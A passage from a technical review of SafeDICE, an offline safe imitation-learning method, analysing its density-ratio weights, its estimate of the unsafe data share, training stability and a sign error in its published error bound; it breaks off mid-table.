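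Several other methods rest on the same identity. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* starts from expert recordings and shows that weighting the pooled data by the expert's density ratio gives the same cloning loss as if the expert had produced all the data. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a clean reference set to weight whole recordings instead of single steps. In the corridor example, preferred trips would get a weight of 1.67 and unsafe trips a weight of 0. Corridor steps would still have an average weight of 0.6 × 1.67 = 1, so the cloned policy would be the same.

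The identity also applies to one of the baselines that Jang and colleagues compare with SafeDICE, their adaptation of discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC). This baseline trains a classifier using a guess η at the unsafe share and weights each recorded pair by one minus the classifier's output. Minimising its loss exactly gives an output of ηd_N/d_U. If η = α, the weights in the corridor example are 0.6, 1 and 0, which are SafeDICE's weights up to a constant factor. With perfect estimates and η = α, the two methods would learn the same policy.

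In the simulated walking task, about 11 per cent of DWBC's runs broke the cost limit, even with the best η from a search over eight values, while none of SafeDICE's did. The difference must come from how the methods estimate the ratio, set the unsafe share and handle errors. For example, DWBC's classifier also takes the current policy's action probabilities as an input, so its task keeps changing during training.

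### What the flow constraint does when estimates are wrong

The flow constraint matters when the estimated ratios are inconsistent with each other. Suppose each trip begins at a fork, where preferred drivers go right and unsafe drivers go left, and each group made half of the unlabelled trips. The discriminator classifies driving on the left road as unsafe, but it can't distinguish steering left from steering right at the fork. Its estimates of exp(r_α) are 1 for steering either way, 0.02 for the left road and 1.98 for the right road.

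Cloning with these numbers as weights sends the car left half the time, because cloning compares only the actions available at the fork. No policy can achieve the estimated target, in which the car enters the left road on half of all trips but does only 1 per cent of its road driving there. The closest occupancy measure to this target that satisfies the flow constraint sends the car left on about 9 per cent of trips. The optimisation reaches this measure by making ν low on the left road, which lowers A_ν for steering towards that road.

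The answer is 9 per cent rather than 1 per cent because the objective also gives weight to the mistaken estimate at the fork. The same mechanism can do harm if the discriminator wrongly marks a safe road as unsafe, because the constraint would then make the policy avoid the turn that leads to that road.

The flow constraint cannot correct an error in α alone. With α set to 0.2 in the corridor example, the subtraction gives (0.5, 0.375, 0.125). The two turns together still get as much weight as the corridor, so this target satisfies the flow constraint and ν again has nothing to correct. The policy then turns unsafely on a quarter of its trips. If α is too high, the subtraction leaves a negative number of visits to the unsafe turn, and r_α is undefined there because it takes the logarithm of a negative number.

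When Jang and colleagues removed the constraint in the walking task, the results got worse. Removing it would have made no difference with exact ratios, so the result suggests that their estimated ratios were inconsistent enough for the constraint to help. However, this experiment covers only one task.

### What the unlabelled data has to look like

The derivation assumes that the unlabelled data has two components, one preferred and one unsafe. Each component can be an average over many drivers. If some drivers turn unsafely half the time, their data mixes safe and unsafe trips, so the subtraction handles it correctly.

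The subtraction fails for behaviour that belongs to neither component. Suppose 10 per cent of the unlabelled trips include a rolling turn, where the car slows but does not stop. This is less dangerous than the unsafe turn, and none of the flagged recordings show it. If 40 per cent of trips still include the unsafe turn, the visits are 0.5 for the corridor, 0.25 for the safe turn, 0.05 for the rolling turn and 0.2 for the unsafe turn. Removing the unsafe drivers' visits and rescaling gives 0.5, 0.417, 0.083 and 0 respectively. The learned policy makes the rolling turn on one trip in six, compared with one in ten in the data. Behaviour that the flagged recordings never show becomes more common because the subtraction removes none of it and the rescaling increases its share of the visits.

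These two cases narrow the objection from Burnwal and colleagues that real recordings span a range of costs. Intermediate costs are harmless when they come from mixing the same safe and unsafe steps in different proportions, but a problem when moderately unsafe drivers do things that the flagged drivers don't.

The derivation also assumes that the flagged recordings are distributed like the unsafe part of the unlabelled data. Suppose there are two unsafe turns, one through a red light and one across the pavement. The unsafe drivers in the unlabelled data make them equally often, and each accounts for 0.1 of the visits. But 80 per cent of the flagged recordings show the red-light turn, perhaps because a camera catches it. Subtracting the true unsafe share of 0.4 would then remove 0.16 from the red-light turn, more than the 0.1 in the data.

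The largest share that can be subtracted without making any visit frequency negative is 0.25. Subtracting it removes the red-light turn, but the policy still crosses the pavement on 20 per cent of its trips, as often as in the unlabelled data. The pavement turn makes up 0.1 of the visits in both datasets, so its density ratio is 1, the same as the corridor's, and the ratio does not distinguish it from ordinary driving.

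Jang and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch in a gridworld with two unsafe routes that appeared in different proportions in the flagged and unlabelled data. They report that SafeDICE avoided both routes completely, whereas the baselines either followed unsafe behaviour or failed to recover the preferred route fully. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a drawing of the learned policy in one small environment, with fainter arrows for less likely actions. The drawing doesn't include a violation rate, and a small remaining probability of unsafe actions would be hard to see.

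Even when the two distributions match, a small flagged set will miss some unsafe behaviour by chance. In the walking task, Jang and colleagues had 10 flagged runs and 2,000 unlabelled ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* examines the equivalent problem for expert recordings. If the density ratio is estimated from simple counts, any good action that appears only in the unlabelled data gets a weight of zero, and the method does no better than cloning the expert recordings alone.

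Gaps in the flagged unsafe recordings lead the policy to copy bad examples, rather than waste good ones as gaps in the expert recordings do. An unsafe action that never appears in the flagged recordings has an estimated d_N of zero, so its weight is 1/(1 − α), the highest possible. In the corridor example that is 1.67, the same as for the safe turn. SafeDICE therefore depends on a discriminator that can recognise unsafe steps missing from the flagged recordings by their resemblance to the flagged ones.

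## Estimating how much unsafe behaviour to remove

SafeDICE needs the unsafe share α and the density ratio d_N/d_U at every recorded pair to build its target. It estimates both with one classifier, trained to distinguish flagged recordings from unlabelled ones.

### From a classifier to a density ratio

The classifier, or discriminator, takes a state-action pair and outputs the probability that the pair came from the flagged unsafe recordings. Jang and colleagues write this output as c(s,a), so in this section c is a probability and not a cost. Training maximises

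E_{d_N}[ln c(s,a)] + E_{d_U}[ln(1 − c(s,a))].

The first term favours high outputs on flagged pairs and the second favours low outputs on unlabelled ones. A single pair contributes d_N ln c + d_U ln(1 − c). The derivative of this with respect to c is d_N/c − d_U/(1 − c), which is zero when

c = d_N/(d_U + d_N).

Rearranging gives 1/c − 1 = d_U/d_N, which converts the classifier's output into a density ratio without modelling either distribution separately. Seo and colleagues, who train similar discriminators for DexDICE, consider direct density estimation intractable when states and actions have many dimensions.

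The formula assumes that the two datasets count equally in training, whatever their sizes. If training drew pairs from one combined pool, every estimate of d_U/d_N in the walking task would be 200 times too large, because the task has 2,000 unlabelled runs and only 10 flagged ones.

Substituting c/(1 − c) for d_N/d_U in SafeDICE's reward gives

r_α = ln { [1 − (1 + α)c] / [(1 − α)(1 − c)] }.

The table applies this to the corridor example, where the true α is 0.4. The last three rows show the quantity inside the logarithm.

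| | Corridor | Safe turn | Unsafe turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator output, c | 0.5 | 0 | 0.714 |
| d_U/d_N = 1/c − 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.4 |
| exp(r_α) with α = 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| exp(r_α) with α = 0.4 | 1 | 1.67 | 0 |
| exp(r_α) with α = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

With α = 0.5, the value for the unsafe turn is negative, so r_α is undefined there. In general, r_α is defined only where α is below d_U/d_N, so the pair with the smallest ratio sets the upper limit on α for the whole dataset.

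### Choosing the largest share that fits

SafeDICE sets α at that limit:

α̂ = min d_U(s,a)/d_N(s,a).

In practice, the algorithm takes the smallest value of 1/c − 1 over the unlabelled data and subtracts 10⁻⁵. In the corridor example these values are 1, infinity and 0.4, so α̂ is 0.4, which is the correct share. Subtracting 10⁻⁵ keeps the logarithm finite, so the unsafe turn has a reward of about −10 instead of minus infinity.

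To see why the minimum gives the right answer, divide the mixture equation d_U = (1 − α)d_P + αd_N by d_N:

d_U/d_N = α + (1 − α) d_P/d_N.

The last term is never negative, so no ratio can be below α. The ratio equals α at any pair that unsafe drivers visit and preferred drivers never do, because unsafe drivers account for all the unlabelled visits there. The smallest ratio is therefore α if at least one such pair exists. Jang and colleagues argue that pairs close to this ideal must exist because the two policies behave differently. They also bound the error in the target when preferred drivers occasionally visit such pairs.

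### Mixture proportion estimation

Mixture proportion estimation is the standard problem of estimating a component's share of a mixture from samples of both. A hospital faces this problem when some records include a diagnosis and the rest may be missing one.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) showed in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that the data alone do not determine the unsafe share. They resolved this with a condition now called irreducibility, which for driving means that preferred behaviour must not itself be a mixture containing some of d_N. The unsafe share is then unique, and it equals the largest multiple of d_N that can be subtracted from d_U without the result becoming negative anywhere. SafeDICE's minimum computes this quantity when the ratios are exact.

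The condition fails in the earlier case where the true share is 0.2 and preferred drivers turn unsafely a quarter of the time. The rule still gives 0.4. The error makes the policy safer here, because subtracting the extra 0.2 also removes the preferred drivers' unsafe turns. But *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that nobody can check directly whether irreducibility holds, because there are no separate samples from the distribution it concerns.

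Blanchard and colleagues also constructed an estimator that converges to the true share as the data grow, but they proved that no estimator can have a guaranteed rate of convergence for every distribution. With enough data, their confidence bounds give only an upper limit on the unsafe share. In a continuous environment, no method can guarantee a lower limit above zero without further assumptions, because preferred behaviour might resemble the unsafe recordings almost everywhere and avoid only a region too small to show up in the sample.

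Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, proved that a stronger assumption makes a rate of convergence possible. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, call this assumption the anchor set condition. It requires a region that the labelled component visits with at least some fixed probability and the other component never visits, such as the unsafe turn in the corridor example. The error then shrinks inversely with the square root of the smaller sample's size. In the walking task, the smaller sample is the 10 flagged runs, so adding more unlabelled runs would improve the guarantee very little.

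These results do not apply to SafeDICE's version of the rule, which takes the minimum over the classifier's outputs at single points. Blanchard and colleagues take the minimum over whole sets of data points and allow for sampling error in each set, which requires too much computation to do directly. Several groups had already proposed estimators based on an extreme classifier output, including Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that such estimators are less robust to errors in the classifier.

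### How the minimum goes wrong

If the discriminator outputs 0.999 for a single unlabelled pair, α̂ falls to 0.001, however accurate the other outputs are. The subtraction then removes almost nothing, and the policy in the corridor example still turns unsafely on nearly 40 per cent of trips.

Smaller errors have a similar effect because the minimum depends on the most extreme one. Suppose the estimates of ln(d_U/d_N) at the unsafe turns have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The smallest of 10,000 estimated ratios would typically be about 0.13 instead of 0.4, which would leave an unsafe turn on 31 per cent of trips. With a million estimates, the smallest would be about 0.09. The real effect is probably weaker because a neural network's errors at similar pairs are correlated, but more unlabelled data can still make the estimated minimum less accurate.

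A discriminator that separates the datasets poorly causes the opposite error. If it outputs 0.5 everywhere, α̂ is almost 1, which would mean that nearly all the unlabelled data is unsafe. But r_α is then zero everywhere, so the policy clones the mixture. A large α̂ therefore doesn't show that the method is removing much unsafe behaviour.

With a slightly better discriminator, a large α̂ amplifies small errors. Suppose the lowest estimated ratio is 0.95, and the ratio for one stretch of ordinary driving is estimated at 0.98 when it is really 1. This error lowers exp(r_α) for that stretch from 1 to 0.61. With α̂ at 0.4, it would lower exp(r_α) only to 0.99.

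Long training can also push α̂ up. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that large networks start to memorise the unlabelled examples and confidently classify as unlabelled even those that belong with the labelled set. In SafeDICE, this would mean low values of c on the pairs over which the method takes the minimum. If c fell below 0.5 on all of them, α̂ would exceed 1, which is impossible for a share and makes r_α undefined again, and the published rule has no safeguard against this.

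### Estimators that count instead

Garg and colleagues propose a more robust method, Best Bin Estimation. It holds out some flagged and unlabelled data, scores them with the classifier, and measures the fraction of each set that scores above a threshold. In the corridor example, a threshold of 0.6 selects only the unsafe turns, which make up 20 per cent of unlabelled steps and 50 per cent of flagged ones, so the estimate is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Errors in individual outputs do not affect the estimate as long as the unsafe turns stay above the threshold and everything else stays below it. SafeDICE's minimum is correct only if the highest output is also numerically correct.

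A threshold of 0.4 would also include the corridor steps and give a ratio of 0.7/1 = 0.7. The method therefore chooses the threshold that minimises the ratio plus an allowance for sampling error, which grows as fewer flagged examples remain. This keeps it from relying on a handful of extreme scores. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true share if some threshold leaves a reasonable number of flagged examples and none from the other component. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the method to estimate how common a condition is among unlabelled examples.

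The estimates can still be inaccurate. In tests where the true share was 0.5, the average error was 0.011 for film reviews, 0.091 for a collection of small photographs, and 0.176 for telling dogs from cats. To get these figures, Garg and colleagues used the true labels to choose when to stop training the classifier, but a practitioner would not have those labels. Their full method, which avoids this problem, alternates between estimating the share and retraining the classifier without the unlabelled examples that look most like the labelled ones. It reduced the errors for the two photograph tasks to 0.026 and 0.078. But with a plain fully connected network on the first photograph task, the full method's error was 0.225, worse than the 0.177 from Best Bin Estimation alone. SafeDICE's discriminator is a small network of that type, although its inputs are joint positions and speeds, which are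 much simpler than photographs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not use a classifier. For each candidate share, their method subtracts that much of the labelled component from the mixture and measures how far the remainder is from the nearest valid distribution. This distance stays near zero up to the true share, then rises. In the corridor example, the rise would start at 0.4, where the number of unsafe turns becomes negative. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) uses related mathematics to estimate the share in a new population, with an error bound that one can calculate in practice. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) proves that its estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, which is the usual basis for a confidence interval.

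The minimum guarantees that r_α is defined at every unlabelled pair, at least when α̂ is below 1. If SafeDICE used one of these estimators instead, the more accurate estimate of α might be larger than the estimated ratio at some pairs, and the logarithm there would need an artificial floor.

Mistakes in the flags need not change the recovered d_P. If a tenth of the flagged trips in the corridor example were preferred trips, α̂ would rise to 0.2/0.45 = 0.44. The subtraction would then remove some preferred trips along with all the unsafe ones, and rescaling would restore d_P exactly. However, α̂ would no longer equal the unsafe share. Estimating that share requires treating both datasets as mixtures, a problem that *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) addresses.

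### What "hyperparameter-free" leaves out

Jang and colleagues call SafeDICE hyperparameter-free because it doesn't require choosing α by trying out policies, which would be risky on a real road. But α̂ depends on several choices made in training the discriminator. For the discriminator, they used two hidden layers of 256 units, a learning rate of 0.0003, batches of 512 and a gradient penalty with a coefficient of 0.1.

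The gradient penalty discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply between similar inputs. A stronger penalty flattens the outputs and tends to raise α̂. The penalty's coefficient therefore affects how much behaviour SafeDICE removes, even though α is not a listed setting. Training time matters too, for the reasons Garg and colleagues found. The published settings give 1 million or 1.2 million training iterations but no separate figure for the discriminator, which SafeDICE trains first.

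In SafeDICE's favour, Jang and colleagues used the same discriminator settings in all five control tasks. One can also tune a discriminator on held-out recordings, without running a policy. But Jang and colleagues do not report the value of α̂ in any task, or how much it varied between training runs.

### Testing the choice of α

On the walking task, Jang and colleagues compared their rule with nine fixed values of α. Five were between 0 and 0.1, and the other four were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They clipped the value inside the logarithm wherever it would have been negative. Performance varied with α, and the value given by their rule performed best.

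This supports the rule, but the sweep probably skipped the correct value of α. The cloned policy's average cost of 152 is about 30 per cent of the way from the preferred runs' 56 to the unsafe runs' 378, which suggests that the unsafe share in this task was around 0.3. If so, fixing α at 0.2 would leave a target that is still 12.5 per cent unsafe, and fixing it at 0.4 would require clipping. A fixed value of 0.3, which was not tested, might have done as well as the rule.

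In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the data instead. They built four unlabelled sets for the walking task, with 250 preferred and 1,000 unsafe runs, 500 and 1,000, 1,000 and 500, and 1,000 and 250. The true share of unsafe runs ranged from 0.8 down to 0.2. SafeDICE outperformed all the baselines at each ratio.

This is better evidence that the rule adapts, because no single fixed value would suit all four datasets. With α fixed at 0.2, for example, the target for the first dataset would still be 75 per cent unsafe. Jang and colleagues conclude that SafeDICE works regardless of the ratio, which goes further than four ratios in one task can show. They knew the true share in each dataset, so they could have tested the estimate directly by reporting α̂ next to it. The results show only how well the final policies performed, which also depends on the flow constraint and the rest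 of training.

### Checks before training a policy

A practitioner can test α̂ using recordings alone. The simplest check is to average c/(1 − c) over unlabelled runs that the discriminator has not seen. This estimates the average of d_N/d_U, which should be 1. In the corridor example it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. Overconfident outputs can push the average far above 1, since a single output of 0.999 adds 999 to the sum. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 also passes, so it's worth checking separately that the discriminator can tell flagged runs from unlabelled ones. The held-out data should consist of whole runs, because neighbouring steps in the same run are nearly identical.

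The next step is to compare the minimum with the first percentile of the estimated ratios and with Best Bin Estimation. If the minimum is 0.02 and the other two estimates are near 0.35, a few extreme outputs probably explain the low minimum, and someone should look at the steps that produced them. Retraining the discriminator with different random seeds and gradient penalties will show how much α̂ depends on these choices.

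One can also test the estimate by changing the unsafe share by a known amount and retraining the discriminator. Adding 20 held-out flagged runs to 80 unlabelled ones should raise an unsafe share of 0.4 to 0.52. If the new estimate barely changes, it isn't measuring the share.

Labelling a random sample by hand may be the best check. If reviewers watch 100 unlabelled trips and judge 40 of them unsafe, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the unsafe share is roughly 0.3 to 0.5. This method needs no discriminator and no assumption about irreducibility. The reviewers must apply the same standard of "unsafe" that was used for the flagged set. The trips must also be of similar length, because α is a share of visits, not trips.

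## Training the networks and extracting the policy

With α̂ chosen, two networks remain to be trained, one for ν and one for the policy. Jang and colleagues' full algorithm takes both the flagged unsafe recordings and the unlabelled recordings, and returns a policy.

1. Train the discriminator c(s,a) to tell flagged state-action pairs from unlabelled ones.
2. Set α̂ to the smallest value of 1/c − 1 over the unlabelled pairs, minus 10⁻⁵. The discriminator and α̂ determine r_α, which stays fixed from here on.
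3. Draw a batch of starting states and a batch of unlabelled steps, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Compute A_ν = r_α(s,a) + γν(s′) − ν(s) for each step, and update ν to lower its objective.
4. Weight each step according to its A_ν, and update the policy to make the recorded actions more probable in proportion to their weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then return the policy.

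The update of ν does not use the policy, so ν could be trained fully before the policy. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *ODICE* that the same is true of their own DICE method, which also alternates between the two updates. Alternating is convenient, but early in training the policy imitates the data using weights from a partly trained ν.

The networks for ν, the policy and the discriminator each have two layers of 256 units and use a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 512. γ is 0.99. Training ran for 1.2 million iterations on the cart-and-pole task, the walking task and a similar task with a four-legged robot, and for 1 million on two navigation tasks. An offline learner can't try out intermediate policies to see which is safest, so someone has to choose the number of iterations in advance.

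### Two changes for numerical stability

The derivation ends with an objective for ν that contains the average of exp(A_ν − 1). If A_ν reaches 10 at one step, that step contributes e⁹, or about 8,100, where a typical step near the solution contributes about 1. Jang and colleagues found this unstable, so their code follows DemoDICE and minimises

(1 − γ)E[ν(s₀)] + ln E_{d_U}[exp(A_ν)].

Adding a constant k to ν in every state raises the first term of the original objective by (1 − γ)k and lowers every A_ν by the same amount. If Z is the average of exp(A_ν) before the change, the best constant satisfies (1 − γ)k = ln Z − 1. Substituting it gives (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀)] + ln Z, which is the new objective. The new objective is therefore the original with the best constant already chosen, so the two have the same minimum value.

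In the corridor example with exact ratios, the original objective required ν to fall from 0 to −100 everywhere. The new objective reaches its minimum of 0 at ν = 0, so a network initialised near zero starts close to the minimum. It also weights each step's gradient by exp(A_ν) divided by the sum of exp(A_ν) over the batch. One step can still dominate a batch, but it can no longer make the update thousands of times larger. Yue and colleagues point out that ValueDICE uses the same logarithmic form of the KL divergence, known as the Donsker–Varadhan representation.

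The second change, self-normalising the weights, follows from the first. Adding a constant to ν leaves the new objective unchanged but rescales every weight, so the weights have no fixed scale. Jang and colleagues remove this arbitrary factor by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch. This introduces a bias, because a batch of mostly unsafe steps then has as much total influence as a batch of mostly safe ones. With 512 steps per batch, the bias is small unless a few steps have most of the weight.

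### One recorded next state

A_ν should contain γE[ν(s′)], where the expectation averages ν over all possible next states. Each recorded transition contains only one next state, and the algorithm uses that state's ν inside the exponential in place of the average. Because the exponential is convex, the resulting estimate is too high on average.

Suppose that overtaking on a wet road ends well half the time, with A_ν = 1, and badly the other half, with A_ν = −1. The average is 0, so the correct weight is exp(0) = 1. Weights computed from single recorded next states are instead exp(1) = 2.72 half the time and exp(−1) = 0.37 the other half, which average 1.54. Staying in lane always has A_ν = 0.3, a weight of 1.35. If the recorded drivers did both equally often, the correct weights produce a policy that overtakes 43 per cent of the time, while the single-next-state weights produce one that overtakes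 53 per cent of the time.

The bias favours actions with uncertain outcomes, which is the wrong direction for a safety method. The same biased objective results from repeating the SafeDICE derivation with a policy that chooses both the action and the next state, subject to a KL penalty for departing from the true transition probabilities. The algorithm therefore plans as if the agent had some control over random outcomes.

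The bias disappears if each action has only one possible outcome. It also disappears if the ratios are exact, because ν is then constant and every next state gives the same A_ν. Neither condition holds on real roads, but physics simulators mostly meet the first, so the published tests probably show little of the bias.

There are two known repairs. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains another network to predict the reward plus γν(s′) by least squares, so the averaging happens before the exponential. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn the weight directly. For the KL divergence, their method minimises the average of y ln y − yA_ν over y. A_ν is outside any exponential, so one next state per step is enough. In the overtaking example the average is y ln y, which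 is smallest at y = 1/e = exp(0 − 1), the correct weight in SafeDICE's original formula. The drawback is having to train an extra network jointly with ν, which SafeDICE avoided with its explicit formula for the weights.

### A few steps with most of the weight

Exponential weights can also leave the policy learning from very few recordings. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

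When all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of steps. With the corridor weights of 1, 1.67 and 0, a typical batch of 512 steps has an n_eff of 384. If 511 steps have a weight of 1 and an error raises A_ν by 6 at the remaining step, that step has a weight of 403 and supplies 44 per cent of the policy update, and n_eff drops to about 5.

If the ratios are exact, d_P/d_U cannot exceed 1/(1 − α), so n_eff over the whole unlabelled dataset is at least 1 − α of its size. If α̂ is 0.4 and n_eff is 10 per cent, either the flow constraint is making large corrections or errors in A_ν are dominating. Inspecting the steps with the highest weights can show which. A high n_eff does not prove that the weights are good, since cloning the entire mixture equally gives the highest possible value. Neighbouring steps in a run are nearly identical, so it is also worth computing n_eff from the total weight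 of each run.

ContraDICE, from *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, replaces the exponential of the learned function with a linear lower bound.

### Do the weights still describe visits?

ν appears twice in A_ν, at the current state and at the next. Mao and colleagues argue that this makes DICE objectives hard to train with neural networks. Consecutive states usually look alike to a network, so an update that lowers ν(s) by 0.1 may lower ν(s′) by 0.1 too. With γ = 0.99, A_ν then rises by only 0.001. Their remedy removes from the gradient at s′ the part that lies along the gradient at s, so the two no longer cancel.

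Mao and colleagues tested their version with ordinary rewards on a standard offline benchmark. On the four larger maze tasks, it scored between 54 and 86. Leaving out the gradient at s′ entirely gave scores between 33 and 66, and OptiDICE, which uses the full gradient, scored 0 on all four. SafeDICE as published also uses the full gradient, but the mazes probably overstate how much this hurts it. In the mazes, ν has to carry information about a distant goal back through many steps, whereas in SafeDICE r_α gives a signal at every step and ν only has to correct inconsistencies.

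The semi-gradient method described earlier leaves out the gradient at s′, which breaks the flow constraint. To measure the effect, *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* used the resulting weights to estimate a policy's return on three simulated locomotion tasks. The typical error was between 88 and 112, and adding the missing ratio of state visits reduced it to between 9 and 26. In the same analysis, the weights from *ODICE* fall somewhere between the weights with and without this ratio, so a more stable update does not guarantee that the weights describe a real policy's visits.

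One can check this without running the policy. Scale the weights to average one, pick any function g of the state, and compute

(1 − γ)E[g(s₀)] + E_{d_U}[w(γg(s′) − g(s))].

If the weights satisfy the flow constraint, the result is zero apart from sampling error. For example, setting g to 1 on an icy road and 0 elsewhere tests whether the reweighted traffic entering that road matches the reweighted traffic on it.

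Invalid visit ratios need not ruin a cloned policy stored as a table, because cloning compares only the actions within a state. But a neural network shares its parameters across states, so Xu and colleagues argue that giving full weight to states a good policy never visits can distort its behaviour in states that matter. When they replaced the full ratio with the within-state one, their method's average score fell from 90.8 to 56.8 on locomotion tasks and from 80.3 to 51.3 on mazes. However, their method also uses the ratio to delete data between rounds of training, and they attribute much of the drop to the broken trajectories that result. SafeDICE deletes no data, so its score would probably fall less.

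### From weights to actions

SafeDICE computes its weights by matching how often states and actions are visited, but it still trains the policy by weighted behaviour cloning, so the policy can drift away from the recorded states. The flow constraint applies to the ideal solution and does not constrain the network that approximates it. If that network leaves the recorded states with a probability of 0.001 per step, 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs will leave them at some point.

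Neither a tabular policy nor a network learns how to recover from places that only unsafe drivers reach, such as the wrong side of the road. If the discriminator classifies those steps as unsafe, r_α there is about −10 and, with a constant ν, their weights are roughly 1/40,000 of the safe turn's. A tabular policy would still copy the unsafe drivers there, as any behaviour clone would. A network receives almost no training signal from those states, so its actions there depend on how it extrapolates from ordinary driving.

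Continuous actions add another error because the policy network usually outputs a normal distribution, which has a single peak. Suppose preferred drivers avoid an obstacle by steering 30 degrees left or 30 degrees right, equally often. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30 degrees. If steering within 10 degrees of straight ahead hits the obstacle, the cloned policy hits it 26 per cent of the time, even though every recorded action was safe and every weight was correct. If the policy always takes the mean action, as is common in deployment, it hits the obstacle every time.

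Weighted cloning directly penalises a policy for giving recorded actions too little probability, but only indirectly for giving probability to other actions. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that DexDICE's safety guarantee covers the ideal solution, whereas its cloned policy gives every action some probability. Correcting proposed actions at deployment only narrows this gap.

A more flexible policy, such as a diffusion model, can represent separate peaks, meaning several distinct kinds of action. One variant of CORSDICE uses its learned weights to guide a diffusion model. With a tight cost limit, this variant was one of two methods out of six that stayed under the limit on all 26 tasks. A diffusion model that cloned only the safe recordings exceeded the limit on many of the tasks, so a flexible policy was not enough on its own to keep the cost under the limit. The CORSDICE variant also had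 cost labels for every step, which SafeDICE does not have.

### Training without the flow constraint or the labels

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on the walking task without the flow constraint, and separately without the flagged unsafe recordings, averaging five runs for each version. Performance fell in both cases. They present the results as learning curves, without a table of final values.

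Performance drops without the labels, as expected. Without flagged recordings, nothing distinguishes unsafe from preferred behaviour, so matching the unlabelled data can do no better than cloning it. The comparison confirms that the improvement depends on the labels, not just on the DICE method.

The flow constraint would be redundant if the estimated ratios were exact, so the drop in performance when it is removed suggests that the estimates contain errors. Some error is unavoidable with finite data. Yue and colleagues note that the visit frequencies in a set of expert recordings typically violate the flow constraint even before a classifier adds its own errors.

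The curves don't show what kind of error the constraint corrected. Because ν combines evidence from many later steps, it could be averaging out random noise in the discriminator or correcting a systematic error, like the one at the fork where both turns looked equally safe. An experiment in a small gridworld could distinguish these. Counting visits there gives almost exact ratios, so removing the constraint should make no difference at first. Researchers could then add each kind of error in known amounts.

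Measuring the violation rate of SafeDICE without the constraint would also help. That version is weighted cloning, much like DWBC, so its rate would show how much of SafeDICE's advantage over DWBC comes from the constraint and how much comes from better estimates of the ratio.

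## What the SafeDICE guarantee does and does not cover

SafeDICE has one theoretical guarantee, Proposition 3.2 in Jang and colleagues' paper. It concerns the target that the method builds from its own estimate of the unsafe share:

d̂_P = (d_U − α̂d_N) / (1 − α̂), where α̂ = min d_U/d_N.

The proposition depends on how rarely preferred drivers do the things that unsafe drivers do. If the ratio d_P/d_N is at most ε at some state-action pair, then

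D_TV(d_P, d̂_P) ≤ ε/(1 + ε).

If preferred drivers make some turn a hundredth as often as unsafe drivers do, then ε = 0.01 and the target is within 0.0099 of preferred behaviour. Jang and colleagues expect ε to be very small in practice.

The printed bound is wrong because of a sign error in the proof. The correct bound is ε, which is at most twice the printed one and almost equal to it when ε is small.

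### Checking the proof

Let m be the smallest value of d_P/d_N. It cannot exceed 1, because d_P and d_N both sum to 1. The proof, in Appendix A.2 of the paper, begins by dividing the mixture equation by d_N and taking the minimum, which gives

α̂ = α + (1 − α)m.

The next step substitutes this into the target. The numerator becomes (1 − α)(d_P − m d_N), as the paper has it. The denominator should be

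1 − α̂ = 1 − α − (1 − α)m = (1 − α)(1 − m).

Between equations 22 and 23, however, the paper writes 1 − α + (1 − α)m. The plus sign then carries through to the final bound. It also produces a target that cannot be right, since (d_P − m d_N)/(1 + m) sums to less than one whenever m is above zero. With the minus sign restored, the target is

d̂_P = (d_P − m d_N)/(1 − m),

which does sum to one. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, use the correct denominator in a closely related proof about subtracting one distribution from another.

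Subtracting d_P from both sides gives the exact error:

D_TV(d_P, d̂_P) = [m/(1 − m)] × D_TV(d_P, d_N).

Since d_P is at least m·d_N everywhere, the two distributions overlap by at least m, so the distance between them is at most 1 − m. The error is therefore at most m, which is at most ε.

The printed bound fails in a case with one state and two actions. The unsafe driver always takes the first action, so d_N = (1, 0), and the preferred driver takes each action half the time, so d_P = (0.5, 0.5). The smallest ratio of d_P to d_N, ε, is therefore 0.5. If a fifth of the data is unsafe, d_U is (0.6, 0.4) and α̂ is 0.6, which leaves a target of (0, 1). The error is 0.5, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.33. Changing d_P to (ε, 1 − ε) gives an error of exactly ε, so no smaller bound that depends only on ε can be correct.

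The printed bound holds when preferred and unsafe behaviour have enough in common, as they do in the corridor example. The paper's main conclusion also holds, because the corrected bound still goes to zero as ε does. As of January 2026, the conference's page for Jang and colleagues' paper showed no erratum. The corrected bound is a new calculation that they have not published.

### With exact ratios, the rule removes too much

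Because m is never negative, α̂ is always at least the true unsafe share, apart from the 10⁻⁵ that the code subtracts. The table shows the corridor example when preferred drivers take the unsafe turn 10 per cent of the time and the true unsafe share is 0.4.

| | Corridor | Safe turn | Unsafe turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, d_P | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
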